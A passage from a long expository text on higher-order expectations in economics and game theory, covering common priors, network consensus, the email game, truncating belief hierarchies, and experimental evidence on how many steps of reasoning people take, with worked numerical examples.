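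Another test for a common prior is that two people have one if there is no bet that both would always expect to win, with this being common knowledge. Hellman notes that this test doesn't identify the prior, whereas Samet's method also provides a way to calculate it. Hellman extends a version of Samet's result to many infinite sets of states, using averages along chains in which people take turns in a fixed order.

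One average can result from many different sets of probabilities. Golub and Morris (2017) explain in *Higher-Order Expectations* that expectations can still reveal a common prior because Samet's theorem covers every possible quantity, including ones that depend on what people have privately seen. If we ask only about facts in the outside world and people's expectations of those facts, matching limits show only that each person has some possible prior that gives the same average for each of these quantities, not that there is a common prior.

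Suppose Ann and Ben both value a project at 5, and neither has any evidence about it. Each has privately tossed a fair coin. Ann thinks the coins are rigged to match 90% of the time, while Ben thinks they are independent. They therefore have no common prior, but Ann's estimate of the project's value, her estimate of Ben's estimate, and so on are all 5, and the same is true starting from Ben. We would have to ask about the coins to detect the disagreement.

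Golub and Morris say in their introduction that two agents always meet the weaker condition. This is true if we compare only the agents' priors about each other's expectations. It can't be right when the condition includes the facts themselves, because Ann's and Ben's chains about the drug converge to 5 and 2.

### Matching some people more than others

In Morris and Shin's game, everyone wants to match the choices of the same group. *Expectations, Networks, and Conventions* (Golub and Morris, 2020) lets each person care about matching particular people. Ann might care mostly about Ben's choice, while Ben cares mostly about Cat's. The same equations can describe prices in a market where each owner may have to resell to particular groups of buyers. In that case, r is the chance of having to resell before the asset pays out.

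They again use a Markov chain, but each position of the token now stands for a person together with what that person has seen. The probability of moving from Ann with one signal to Ben with another is

Ann's weight on matching Ben × the probability she gives to his having that signal

These probabilities form a Markov matrix, with one row and one column for each position. To find Ann's second-order average expectation, we start the token at her position, move it one step and take the expected value of the estimate of whoever it reaches. Each further step adds one order. In the long run, the share of time the token spends at each position doesn't depend on where it started, as long as all the positions are connected.

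As r approaches 1, everyone's choice therefore approaches the same number, which Golub and Morris call the consensus expectation. It is the average of all the estimates people might have, each weighted by the long-run share of time the token spends at the corresponding position. Even a slight concern for the facts settles which number people choose, whereas if r were exactly 1, nobody would care about the facts and any number could be an equilibrium.

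Suppose nobody has private information, but Ann estimates a project's value at 4, Ben at 10 and Cat at 8. Ann and Cat both want to match only Ben, who cares equally about matching each of them. The token spends half its time on Ben and a quarter on each of the others, so the consensus is

¼ × 4 + ½ × 10 + ¼ × 8 = 8

These shares are called eigenvector centralities. A person's share is larger the more others want to match them, especially if those others have large shares themselves. Ben counts twice as much as Ann because of his position in the network, even if his estimate is no better than hers. If everyone has a common prior, however, the network doesn't affect the consensus, which is the expected value under that prior given whatever is common knowledge.

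Without a common prior, small differences in what people believe about each other can have large effects. Golub and Morris describe a contagion of optimism that happens when people whose estimates aren't close to the highest possible think the average person they deal with is slightly more optimistic than they are.

For example, suppose estimates range from 0 to 100 in steps of one. Ann thinks Ben's estimate is one point above hers with probability 60% and one point below with probability 40%, and Ben thinks the same about Ann's estimate relative to his. A step that would go outside the range leaves the estimate unchanged. Each step of the token raises the estimate by 0.2 on average until it nears the top, and the consensus is about 98. Someone whose own estimate is 30 would therefore choose about 98 when r is extremely close to 1. But it takes many steps to climb that far, so this person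 would choose only about 32 with r at 0.9 and about 49 with r at 0.99.

The person with the worst information can also have the most influence, which Golub and Morris call the tyranny of the least-informed. Suppose Ann's prior estimate of a project's value is 0 and Ben's is 10. Both then get excellent private evidence. Ann gives her evidence 99% of the weight and her prior 1%, while Ben gives his evidence 90% and his prior 10%. If the project is worth 5 and their evidence is accurate, Ann's estimate is 4.95 and Ben's is 5.5.

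If they care almost entirely about matching each other, though, they both choose about 9.1. Ann knows that Ben relies slightly on his prior, he knows that she will allow for this, and so on. Each of Ben's steps in this reasoning moves the expected number a tenth of the way to 10, while each of Ann's moves it only a hundredth of the way to 0. When r is 0.9, they choose about 6.4 and 6.6. Golub and Morris prove that, in the limit where people care only about matching, the least-informed person's prior dominates if that person's information is sufficiently worse than everyone else's, even if that information is very good.

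### When people don't trust one set of probabilities

All these results assume that each person calculates an expected value from a single set of probabilities. Someone who is unsure which probabilities are right, and is averse to that ambiguity, values an option more cautiously. Cerreia-Vioglio, Corrao and Lanzani (2023), in *(Un-)Common Preferences, Ambiguity, and Coordination*, extend Samet's and Golub and Morris's results to such people.

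Chains of valuations still converge to a number that doesn't depend on anyone's private information, as long as everyone keeps appearing in the chain. The number is the same for every order exactly when everyone's later valuations fit one shared rule for valuing options before anyone learns anything. Under this rule, valuing an option directly must give the same answer as valuing each person's later valuation of it. This condition is demanding for people who are averse to ambiguity, so the price of an asset they trade will usually depend on the order in which they trade.

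Caution can also disappear when people care mostly about matching each other. Suppose a project pays 10 if it succeeds. Everyone thinks a 50% chance of success is most plausible but also considers other probabilities, p. For each p, they add a penalty of 25 × (p − ½)² to the expected payoff, 10p, and they value the project at the lowest total. The penalty limits the influence of implausible probabilities. The total is lowest at p = 30%, where it equals 4, so a person acting alone values the project at 4 instead of 5.

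If this person also wants to match others who think the same way, only a share 1 − r of the payoff depends on whether the project succeeds. The possible loss from a bad probability shrinks with that share, but the penalty for considering that probability stays the same. The common valuation is 5 − (1 − r), which rises from 4 when r is 0 to 4.9 when r is 0.9, and approaches 5 as r approaches 1. If the true chance of success is 30%, the project is worth only 3, so wanting to match others makes the valuation less accurate.

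Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If everyone most trusts the same set of probabilities, the limiting price is the expected value under those probabilities, however much people worry that the probabilities are wrong. This holds even if people differ in how cautious they are and in whom they want to match. If they don't share one most trusted set of probabilities, the limiting price can still reflect some caution.

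## Closing the infinite regress or cutting it short

Ann's chain of estimates about Ben's estimates never ends. She can describe the whole chain in a compact form and solve it exactly, but then she has to know how everyone's evidence is related. She can also stop after a few steps and accept some error. Stopping early works well in many problems, but in some the answer can be wrong however many steps she takes.

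### One label for a whole hierarchy

Harsanyi's single probability distribution relies on giving each person a type, a label for everything the person privately knows. Suppose Ann and Ben have each studied a project, and each study came out either high or low. The table gives the probability of each pair of results and the project's value in each case.

| | Ben high | Ben low |
|---|---|---|
| Ann high | 40%, worth 10 | 10%, worth 5 |
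| Ann low | 10%, worth 5 | 40%, worth 0 |

If Ann's study came out high, she thinks Ben's did too with probability 0.4/0.5, or 80%. She therefore estimates the project's value at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. If her study came out low, her estimate is 1. The table is symmetrical, so Ben's estimates are also 9 and 1. If Ann's study came out high, she therefore expects his estimate to be 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4. Each further order averages the row above it in the same way.

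| Order of expectation | High type | Low type |
|---|---|---|
| First: the project's value | 9 | 1 |
| Second: the other's estimate | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| Third: what the other expects one's own estimate to be | 6.44 | 3.56 |

Ann could continue for as long as she liked, but she doesn't have to. Suppose both want to match each other's valuations, with a coordination weight of one half. If H is the high type's valuation and L is the low type's, then

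H = ½ × 9 + ½ × (0.8H + 0.2L)

L = ½ × 1 + ½ × (0.2H + 0.8L)

The solution is about 7.86 for H and 2.14 for L. Two equations are enough because each person has only two types.

In 1985, Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved, under fairly general conditions, that every possible hierarchy of beliefs fits this scheme, which Harsanyi had not done. Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel gave another construction in 1993. A hierarchy contains Ann's beliefs about the facts, then her beliefs about the facts and Ben's first-order beliefs together, and so on. It has to be coherent, so if her second-order belief implies a 60% chance of success, her first-order belief can't be 70%. It must also be common knowledge that everyone's beliefs are coherent. The set of all such hierarchies is called the universal type space. Each hierarchy in it corresponds to exactly one probability distribution over the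 facts and the other people's hierarchies. Ann's whole hierarchy therefore determines what she believes about Ben's type, so no further beliefs need to be specified.

Casaburi, Piccioli and Vivo (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Principle for Pricing Data as a Commodity*, call this space "the correct general answer" but useless for computation, because even second-order beliefs are probability distributions over a continuum of other probability distributions. To calculate values, people use a small table like Ann and Ben's instead.

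The objection to a small table is that everyone has to know it. Ann's second-order expectation of 7.4 is right only if Ben thinks the two studies agree 80% of the time. If he might think they agree only 60% of the time, the table needs another type for him, and Ann needs a belief about how likely that type is. A bigger table can include this doubt, but it too must be common knowledge. Weinstein and Yildiz, in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, point out that building such a table requires assumptions about high orders of belief that nobody can check. How much these assumptions matter depends on how strongly people's choices respond to beliefs at those orders.

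### Stopping after a few steps

In Morris and Shin's matching game, each order of expectation counts r times as much as the one before. If Ann works out the first k orders, the ones she leaves out have a total weight of rᵏ. Every higher-order expectation is an average of estimates that people might have, so it lies between the lowest and the highest of them. Ann can use any number in that range for the missing orders, and her error will be at most

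rᵏ × (highest estimate − lowest estimate)

| Coordination weight r | Largest error after five steps, as a share of the range | Steps needed to get below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 7 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 21 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 44 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 459 |

Using the midpoint of the range for the missing orders halves the largest possible error, and the actual error is often much smaller. In the two-type example, the first three orders contribute 7.155 to the high type's valuation, leaving a weight of one eighth for the higher orders. The estimates range from 1 to 9, so the error could be as large as 1, or 0.5 if the midpoint of 5 is used. Using the midpoint gives Ann a valuation of 7.78, only 0.08 below the exact answer, because the higher orders were already approaching 5.

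A similar result holds for many other games. Weinstein and Yildiz, in *Impact of Higher-Order Uncertainty*, show that the largest effect of beliefs above order k falls exponentially as k rises if a condition they call "global stability under uncertainty" holds. Roughly, the condition requires that a change in what Ann expects others to do changes her own best choice by a smaller amount. Huo and Takayama (2024), in *Rational Expectations Models with Higher-Order Beliefs*, note that the matching game meets this condition whenever r lies between −1 and 1.

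### Emails that never settle anything

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, describes a problem where stopping early isn't safe. In this retelling, Ann and Ben are funders, and the payoffs are ten times those in Weinstein and Yildiz's version. A project is equally likely to be good or bad. If the project is good, each gets 4 if both fund it, but a lone funder loses 6. If it is bad, each loses 4 if both fund it, and a lone funder loses 14. Not funding always pays 0. If it were common knowledge that the project was good, "both fund" and "neither funds" would both be equilibria.

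Only Ann learns whether the project is good. If it is, her computer automatically emails Ben's, his confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 50% chance of going missing, and the exchange ends when one does. Ann and Ben then decide separately, each knowing only how many messages their own computer has sent and received.

If the project is bad, Ann won't fund it. Ben receives no message if the project is bad (probability 50%) or if it is good and the first message is lost (probability 25%). Without a message, he therefore thinks the project is bad with probability ⅔. Even if Ann would fund a good project, his expected payoff from funding would be ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × (−14) = −8, so he doesn't fund it.

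Suppose Ann knows the project is good but has received no confirmation. Either her message was lost (25%) or Ben's reply was (12.5%), so she thinks it is two-thirds likely that Ben heard nothing and won't fund. Her expected payoff from funding is at most ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × (−6) = −2⅔. Ben faces the same calculation if he has received one message but no reply to his confirmation, and so does whoever is waiting for a reply at each later step.

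| Who | What they have seen | Highest possible payoff from funding |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | The project is bad | −4 |
| Ben | No message | −8 |
| Ann | The project is good, no confirmation | −2.67 |
| Ben | One message, no further reply | −2.67 |
| Ann | One confirmation, no further reply | −2.67 |

So nobody ever funds the project. After twenty messages, both know that it is good, both know that the other knows, and so on for many more levels, but they still give up a payoff of 4 each. More reliable email wouldn't help. Ann needs to be at least 60% sure that Ben will fund before funding is worthwhile, but even if only one message in a million went missing, she would think it slightly more likely that her last message had gone missing than that the reply had.

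According to *Faulty Communication*, coordination still fails when messages are timed more realistically, and when more than two players meet in public but never all at once. But this failure depends on the messages going back and forth. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way instead of telling only one. If the mediator's messages are reliable enough, the players can coordinate without common knowledge.

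Weinstein and Yildiz also give a mirror image of the game. Suppose the alternative to a good project is an excellent one, which pays each person 12 if both fund it and pays a lone funder 2. Ann always funds an excellent project. If Ben hears nothing, he thinks the project is two-thirds likely to be excellent, so he expects funding to pay at least ⅔ × 12 + ⅓ × (−6) = 6. Ann then funds a good project even without a confirmation, because she thinks it is two-thirds likely that Ben heard nothing and will fund, and ⅔ × 4 + ⅓ × (−6) is positive. The same reasoning applies at every later message, so everyone funds.

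After twenty messages, Ann's beliefs in the two games are the same up to about the twentieth order. In both, she knows that the project is good, that Ben knows this, and so on. Yet she should fund the project in only one of the games, and she couldn't tell which game she was in from the first ten orders alone.

### Whether distant doubts should worry an estimator

Weinstein and Yildiz proved in 2007 that the email game is not a rare exception. Their theorem concerns rationalizable actions, which are those that survive when we cross out every action that is never a best reply, then every action that is never a best reply to what remains, and so on. If a model with finitely many types leaves Ann with several rationalizable actions, then for each of these actions and any number k, there is another type of Ann whose first k orders of belief are almost the same but who has only that one rationalizable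 action. That action remains her only rationalizable one if this second type's beliefs change very slightly.

The proof works like the email game. It assumes that for every action there are conceivable circumstances in which it would be best whatever other people did, as refusing is for Ann when the project is bad. We start with someone certain of being in such circumstances. We then construct a second person whose beliefs about people like the first make the action we want the only best reply, a third whose beliefs about people like the second do the same, and so on. After enough steps, the unusual circumstances appear only in beliefs of a very high order, but they still determine the choice.

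This causes trouble for any rule that picks one equilibrium from several, such as a rule that picks the equilibrium that is best for everyone. The rule's prediction is robust only if it is true of every rationalizable action, in which case the rule wasn't needed. Assuming a common prior doesn't help much because, as Weinstein and Yildiz explain in a related working paper, it places no significant restriction on any finite number of orders of belief.

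The theorem's assumptions are strong, though. Penta (2012), in *Higher Order Uncertainty and Information*, objects that the theorem treats people as having no information about payoffs, which is unnatural in many settings. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, adds that dropping all common knowledge about payoffs is often an unnecessarily demanding test. If everyone knows that no project could be bad enough to refuse when the other person funds it, the chain of refusals in the email game can't start. But when people choose from a continuous range, such as a range of prices, Weinstein and Yildiz, in *Sensitivity of Equilibrium Behavior to Higher-Order Beliefs in Nice Games*, don't need the assumption that every action could be best, and they work out exactly which choices distant beliefs could lead to.

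A doubt also has to be likely enough to start the chain. Suppose 1% of projects are bad and 10% of messages go missing. If Ben hears nothing, he thinks there is a 9% chance that the project is bad. If Ann funds every good project, funding pays him about 2.3 on average, so he funds too. Funding every good project is then an equilibrium again, and so is never funding. In the mirror-image game, the chain starts only if messages go missing more than a third of the time. Weinstein and Yildiz accept that their approach is meant for situations with no earlier stage whose probabilities everyone knows. They note that Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris, who also required the prior probabilities to be similar, reached a different conclusion.

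These cases should worry someone who faces an all-or-nothing choice that benefits them only if others make it too. More steps of reasoning won't help, and it would be more useful to arrange a meeting where everyone hears the same news together. An estimator needn't worry if their valuation is a weighted average of the facts and other people's valuations, with a moderate weight r on the latter. At r = 0.5, doubts beyond the fifth order can move the answer by at most about 3% of the range.

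### Forecasting other people's forecasts

So far, people have received their evidence once. If new signals keep arriving, even writing down the chain becomes difficult. Ann needs to update her estimate of the fact each period. To predict Ben's valuation, she also needs a running estimate of his estimate, which depends on signals he saw in the past. She needs to track his estimate of hers too, which changes over time in its own way. Each order adds another estimate to track, and the whole history of signals may matter. Robert Townsend raised this problem in 1983 in *Forecasting the Forecasts of Others*.

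Huo and Takayama show that this endless record is often unnecessary. Their simplest case is the matching game with a fact that changes over time. Each period, the fact keeps a share ρ of its previous value and receives a random shock. Everyone gets a new private signal, and σ² is the variance of a signal's error divided by the variance of the shocks. The average valuation then follows a short rule:

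average valuation = m × last period's average valuation + (1 − m/ρ) × the fact

where

m = ½ × (A − √(A² − 4)) and A = 1/ρ + ρ + (1 − r)/(ρσ²)

The quantity m contains the effect of all the higher-order expectations. The coordination weight r appears only in (1 − r)/σ², the same discount on private signals as in Morris and Shin's game.

Suppose σ² is 1, everything starts at 0, and the fact then jumps to 10. After that, there are no more shocks, and the fact keeps 90% of its value each period.

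| Periods since the jump | The fact | Average valuation, r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 9 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 7.1 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

When r is 0, valuations nearly catch up with the fact by the third period. When r is 0.9, each person waits for the others to react and knows that they are waiting too, so by the third period the average valuation is less than two thirds of the fact and is still rising while the fact falls.

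Huo and Takayama look directly for a rule for using signals that is a best reply to itself, instead of calculating the orders one by one. They first apply the Kalman filter, a standard method for updating estimates as signals arrive, to turn Ann's signals into a series of surprises that are unrelated to each other. They then use the Wiener filter to forecast the average valuation from these surprises without assuming in advance how that average moves. When they require Ann's rule to match everyone else's, one constant remains unknown, and only one value of it gives a rule that doesn't use future signals.

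Huo and Takayama prove that a finite record is enough if the signals follow ARMA processes, in which each value depends on a limited number of past values and shocks, even when people's choices depend on what others did earlier or will do later. A finite record may not be enough when the signals include something the group produces, such as a market price. The price depends on how people use their signals, which in turn depends on what they learn from the price. They give an example that no finite record can describe. In such cases, economists usually approximate the answer by keeping only a limited number of past signals or orders of expectation. Because traders learn from prices, the exact method leaves out many of the markets where forecasts of forecasts matter most.

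### Beliefs that run only one way

The chain also becomes finite if people never suspect that anyone knows more than they do. Casaburi and colleagues use this idea to study what data are worth to people betting on the next toss of a possibly biased coin. Suppose Cat has seen only a public record of past tosses and puts the chance of heads at 50%. Ben has bought some extra data from Ann and puts it at 65%. Ann has the longest record and puts it at 80%.

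Each person knows all the data that less-informed people have, but is certain that better-informed people have only the same data as they do. Everyone also believes that everyone else thinks this way. Any chain of beliefs then ends at the estimate of the least-informed person in it.

| Chain | Chance of heads |
|---|---|
| What Ann thinks Ben believes | 65% |
| What Ann thinks Ben thinks Ann believes | 65% |
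| What Cat thinks Ann believes | 50% |
| What Ann thinks Cat thinks Ben believes | 50% |

With this ordering, the first-order estimates determine all the others, so N estimates are enough for N people. Otherwise, three people who were certain of each other's beliefs would need 3 numbers for the first order, 6 for the second and 12 for the third, and the count would keep doubling.

The bets can then be worked out from the bottom up. Cat finds an equilibrium for a game in which everyone believes 50%. Ben takes her bet as given and finds an equilibrium between himself and an imaginary Ann who believes 65%. The real Ann takes both bets as given and chooses her best reply. She has an advantage over Ben because she knows he is preparing for an opponent with less data than she has.

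In this model, Cat is certain of something false. No common prior could produce her beliefs, so the theorems that rule out betting on private information don't apply, and she keeps betting against people who know more than she does. Casaburi and colleagues chose this deliberately and acknowledge that the resulting bets aren't a Nash equilibrium of any single game. Bacchetta and van Wincoop's ranked investors also have simple higher-order expectations, but they don't make this kind of mistake. The one-way model is therefore most useful when less-informed people have no idea that anyone knows more. If Cat begins to wonder why Ann is so willing to bet, Cat's beliefs about Ann's data matter again, and the rule no longer gives the right answer.

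## Finding out how far other people reason

Ann can base her expectations on a fixed point only if other people reach it. Reaching it can take many steps of reasoning, and people may stop early or expect others to. Ann's best choice then depends on where they stop, so she needs evidence about their depth of reasoning, meaning how many steps of "what they think I think" they carry out.

### Two ways to count the steps

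Economists often study depth of reasoning with a numerical version of Keynes's newspaper competition. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0, because at any higher common number each player would do better by going lower. But if the other players' numbers average 36, the best guess is about 24, and a player who guesses 0 will almost certainly lose.

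In level-k models, a level-0 player chooses without thinking about the others, and these guesses average 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0, so she guesses two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 22.2. Players at higher levels likewise assume that everyone else is exactly one level below them.

Cognitive hierarchy models, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong set out in 2004, drop this last assumption. A player who takes k steps assumes that everyone else takes fewer, and she knows the relative numbers of people who stop at each earlier step. In the standard version, the number of steps follows a Poisson distribution, so the average determines the whole distribution. If the average is 1.5, about 22% of people take no steps and 33% take one. A two-step player then thinks that 40% of the others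 take no steps and 60% take one. She expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses 26.7.

| Steps | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| No limit | 0 | 22.3 |

As players reason further, their guesses approach the equilibrium in the level-k model, but in the cognitive hierarchy model they approach 22.3, which is two thirds of the average guess in this population. Players who reason further in the cognitive hierarchy model have a more accurate picture of the others, so they guess closer to the winning number.

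### What people guess

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the two-thirds game with 67 people in four groups. Each group played four rounds and saw all the results after each one, and the winner of a round received about $13. The average first-round guess was 36.7, so the best guess was about 25, and nobody chose 0. In these groups and three others that played with one half instead of two thirds, nearly half of the guesses were close to one or two steps from 50, and at most a tenth were at three steps or more.

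Guesses fell quickly with repetition. The table shows the mean of the four groups' averages.

| Round | Average guess | Two thirds of the previous round's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.7 | |
| 2 | 23.9 | 24.5 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 10.6 |

The starting point for people's reasoning moved between rounds, which made it look as if they were learning to reason more deeply. Measured from the previous round's average, the most common guess was two steps down in every later round, and Nagel concluded that depth had not increased. This fairly describes most players, although the share at three steps rose from 12% in the second round to 25% in the fourth. Most of the changes fitted a simpler rule, in which players who had guessed too high went further below the previous average the next time, and those who had guessed too low did the opposite.

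A player in these groups could have done well by expecting each new average to be two thirds of the last one. Even after four rounds, only one of the 67 players guessed below 1. Repetition brings people to an equilibrium much faster when the best guess doesn't change between rounds. In a version where the target was four thirds of the average, 100 was already the best guess in the second round, and 68% of players chose it by the fourth.

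Newspapers later ran the two-thirds game on a far larger scale. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) compares contests in three publications, whose readers had one to two weeks to enter.

| Publication | Entries | Prize | Average | Winning number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | 1,476 | Two business-class tickets to the US | 18.9 | 13 |
| Expansión (Spain) | 3,696 | About $800 | 25.5 | 17.0 |
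| Spektrum der Wissenschaft (Germany) | 2,728 | About $600 | 22.1 | 14.7 |

The most popular numbers were again 33 and 22, but this time the equilibrium was popular too, with about 13% of entries. Many readers who understood the equilibrium didn't choose it. Nagel and colleagues looked at 50 of the German entrants who had explained the reasoning that leads to 0, and found that 58% of them picked something higher because they expected others not to get that far. Even so, the 50 overestimated how far other people would reason. Their average choice was 6, well below the winning number.

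The entrants who best judged how far other people would reason had collected data. Twenty-one German readers said they had first tried the game on friends, relatives or classmates, and half of these readers guessed between 12 and 17, compared with 14% of all entrants. One reader ran it with 150 people on the internet, got a winning number of 14.8, and entered 14.2.

The newspapers offered larger prizes than the laboratory, but they also gave people more time and reached a different public, so the lower guesses don't show that higher stakes make people think further. Time probably matters, since about 7% of students with little game theory chose the equilibrium when they had a week to answer at home. Training probably matters too, since between 20% and 40% chose it in groups of game theorists and other economists. The Financial Times also printed an example in which 20 won, which may have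 lowered its average guess.

### Measuring depth without guessing where people start

A guess of 22 could come from two steps of reasoning that start at 50, one step that starts at 33, or a fondness for the number 22, and we can't tell which from a single guess.

In *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games* (2006), Costa-Gomes and Crawford had each subject play 16 different games, so that each way of reasoning would produce its own pattern of guesses. Suppose Ann can guess from 100 to 500 and wants to hit 0.7 times Ben's guess, while Ben can guess from 100 to 900 and wants to hit 1.5 times hers. If level-0 players guess the middle of their range on average, Ann guesses 350 at level 1, 315 at level 2 and 367.5 at level 3, but 500 in equilibrium. The order of these guesses changes with the ranges and multiples, so a subject whose guesses match one rule across many games is unlikely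 to have matched it by chance.

Costa-Gomes and Crawford also tracked which details of the games their subjects looked up. Most subjects understood the games and tried to earn as much as they could, but many had too simple a picture of what the other player would do. Such mistakes are systematic, so an estimator can partly predict them, more easily than mistakes that come from confusion.

The method still needs an assumption about level 0. Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher‐Order Rationality*, avoids it by using games in which the players form a ring. Suppose Ann's payoff depends on her own action and Ben's, Ben's depends on his own and Cat's, and Cat has one action that is best for her whatever anyone else does. A second game differs only in Cat's payoffs, which make a different action best for her. Cat should switch actions between the games if she is rational. Ben's payoffs are the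 same in both, so he has a reason to switch only if he believes that Cat is rational. Ann has a reason to switch only if she believes that Ben is rational and that he believes Cat is. The experimenter has to assume that people who don't reason that far round the ring will act the same way in both games, but doesn't have to assume which action they will choose.

Kneeland found that 93% of subjects were rational, 71% were also willing to rely on others being rational, 44% went one order further and 22% went at least one order beyond that. Each group includes the next, so 7% of subjects failed the first test, 22% passed only the first, 27% passed only the first two and 22% passed only the first three.

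All these methods measure the depth people show, which may be less than the depth they are capable of. Someone who could work out ten steps will take two if she thinks the others will take one.

### Whether depth carries over

When people play against each other, the evidence that depth of reasoning is a fixed trait is weak, so Ann may not be able to measure Ben's depth once and use it everywhere. In *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games* (Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues, 2020), the same subjects played several kinds of game, and the correlation between their depth in ring games and in guessing games was only 0.10.

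In *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, Chen, Fong and Lin (2023) suspected that people's reasoning ability is steadier across games than their choices suggest, because those choices also depend on beliefs about opponents. They told subjects that they were playing against computers programmed to be fully rational, so subjects had no reason to stop short of their full depth of reasoning. Subjects reasoned further than they did against other people's choices. About 38% showed the same depth in ring games and guessing games, but about 32% would have done so by chance. Subjects' ranks were steadier than their exact depths. For two subjects picked at random, the one who reasoned further in the first game was more than three times as likely to be ahead in the second as to be behind.

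There does seem to be an underlying ability, but Ann seldom needs to know it. She needs to know what Ben will do when he faces her, which also depends on what he thinks of her. Chen and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which subjects changed their choices according to whom they faced. In one, the opponents were other subjects, economics graduate students, or players who chose at random. In the other, they were students of the humanities or of mathematics and science, or people with high or low scores on a comprehension test. Results from games between people similar to those Ann is dealing with are therefore more useful to her than a test of anyone's limits.

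### Public signals in the laboratory

Depth of reasoning also affects how people use evidence. In experiments published in 2014, Camille Cornand and Frank Heinemann tested Morris and Shin's matching game, where the equilibrium favours public signals. Subjects gave the public signal more weight than an equally precise private one, but less than it gets in equilibrium. Their behaviour was closer to level 2, if level 1 means choosing one's own best estimate of the fact. With a coordination weight of one half and equally precise signals, the public signal gets 50% of the weight at level 1, 62.5% at level 2 and 66.7% in equilibrium.

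Whether to publish a signal can depend on how far people reason about each other. In the earlier example with a coordination weight of 0.75, publishing a signal one eighth as precise as each private one raised the average squared error from 1 to 1.33. If everyone reasons at level 2 instead, publishing lowers the error to 0.94, so a poor public signal does harm in this example only if people reason far enough.

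### What managers think other managers expect

In laboratory games, people get a clear problem and a few minutes to solve it. For *Do You Know That I Know That You Know…?*, Coibion, Gorodnichenko and colleagues instead surveyed the managers of 1,025 firms in New Zealand in late 2017 and early 2018. They asked the managers what inflation they expected over the next year and what they thought other managers expected.

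The averages were almost the same, at 3.4% and 3.5%, although only 2% of managers gave the same answer to both questions. Managers disagreed less about what others expected (a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points) than about inflation itself (3.1 points), and they were surer of their answers about others. A simple model with public and private signals predicts both results, since everyone knows that everyone else has seen the public news. But it also predicts that managers' uncertainty will match their disagreement, whereas the typical manager's uncertainty about inflation was only 1.1 points, and managers didn't realise how much their expectations differed.

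Coibion and colleagues then gave randomly chosen groups different pieces of news and asked for new forecasts. The table shows how much of a one-point difference between two managers' original inflation forecasts remained afterwards. The figure for the group given no news is below 1 mainly because the second question had a different format.

| News | Difference remaining |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.7 |
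| Other managers' average forecast (3.3%) | 0.50 |
| What managers on average think others forecast (3.5%) | 0.09 |
| Recent inflation | 0.06 |

The third row is surprising because, in the basic model, higher-order expectations should be less informative than the forecasts themselves, since they depend more on public news that managers already have. For the model to explain the result, managers would have to believe that this news was about ten times as precise. A version in which managers hold different long-run views of inflation can reproduce the pattern, partly because the regression then misstates how strongly people respond, but the survey doesn't contain enough information to test that version properly. The effect was still present three months later.

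The managers also played the two-thirds game for a prize of $500. They guessed 33 on average, or 21 excluding those who answered in under 20 seconds. If depth of reasoning shaped their views about inflation, deeper thinkers should have distinguished more sharply between their own forecasts and other people's. Coibion and colleagues found no clear link, although they caution that the groups at each depth were small and that a guessing game may not capture how managers think about their business.

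### Valuing an option against other people's depth

Ann can use this evidence by treating depth like any other unknown. She works out what a person at each depth would do, estimates what share of people stop there, and uses those shares as probabilities to average the option's payoffs. In the guessing game, only the average guess matters, but for an all-or-nothing project she needs the probability that enough other people will act.

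The best source for the probabilities is a trial of the same decision with similar people, like the one the German reader ran. The next best is results from earlier rounds. If Ann has neither, she can borrow figures from a similar game, but she should try a wide range of them because people's depth of reasoning carries over so poorly from one game to another.

Take the email game, where a good project pays Ann 4 if Ben also funds it and costs her 6 if he doesn't. If p is the chance that he funds it, her valuation is

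4p − 6(1 − p) = 10p − 6

In equilibrium nobody funds, so p is 0 however many messages get through. But after twenty messages, Ben has to follow about twenty steps of reasoning to see why he should refuse. Suppose people who don't follow the reasoning fund a project they know is good. As a cautious guess, Ann can use Kneeland's figures and assume that everyone in the deepest group, 22% of people, follows every step and refuses. Then p is 0.78 and the project is worth 1.8 to her. If she assumes the 7% who failed the first test also refuse, it is worth 1.1.

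Her decision changes only if p falls below 0.6, so up to 40% of people could refuse and funding would still be right. The true share who refuse may well be smaller than 22%, because even someone who follows the whole chain of reasoning may fund if they expect others not to follow it. The newspaper readers who knew the equilibrium and guessed higher reasoned the same way.

If Ann has received no confirmation, however, Ben has probably heard nothing. If so, he can see without thinking about her that he should refuse. Even if the 7% who failed Kneeland's first test would fund anyway, p is at most about 0.38, so Ann should keep her money.

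## When no consistent estimates exist, or several sets do

Ann can use a fixed point only if one exists, and it gives her a clear answer only if it is the only one. The concern equations whose values diverged still had an algebraic solution. Other problems have no solution, and the simplest of these involve a published forecast and the people who react to it.

### A forecast that changes what it forecasts

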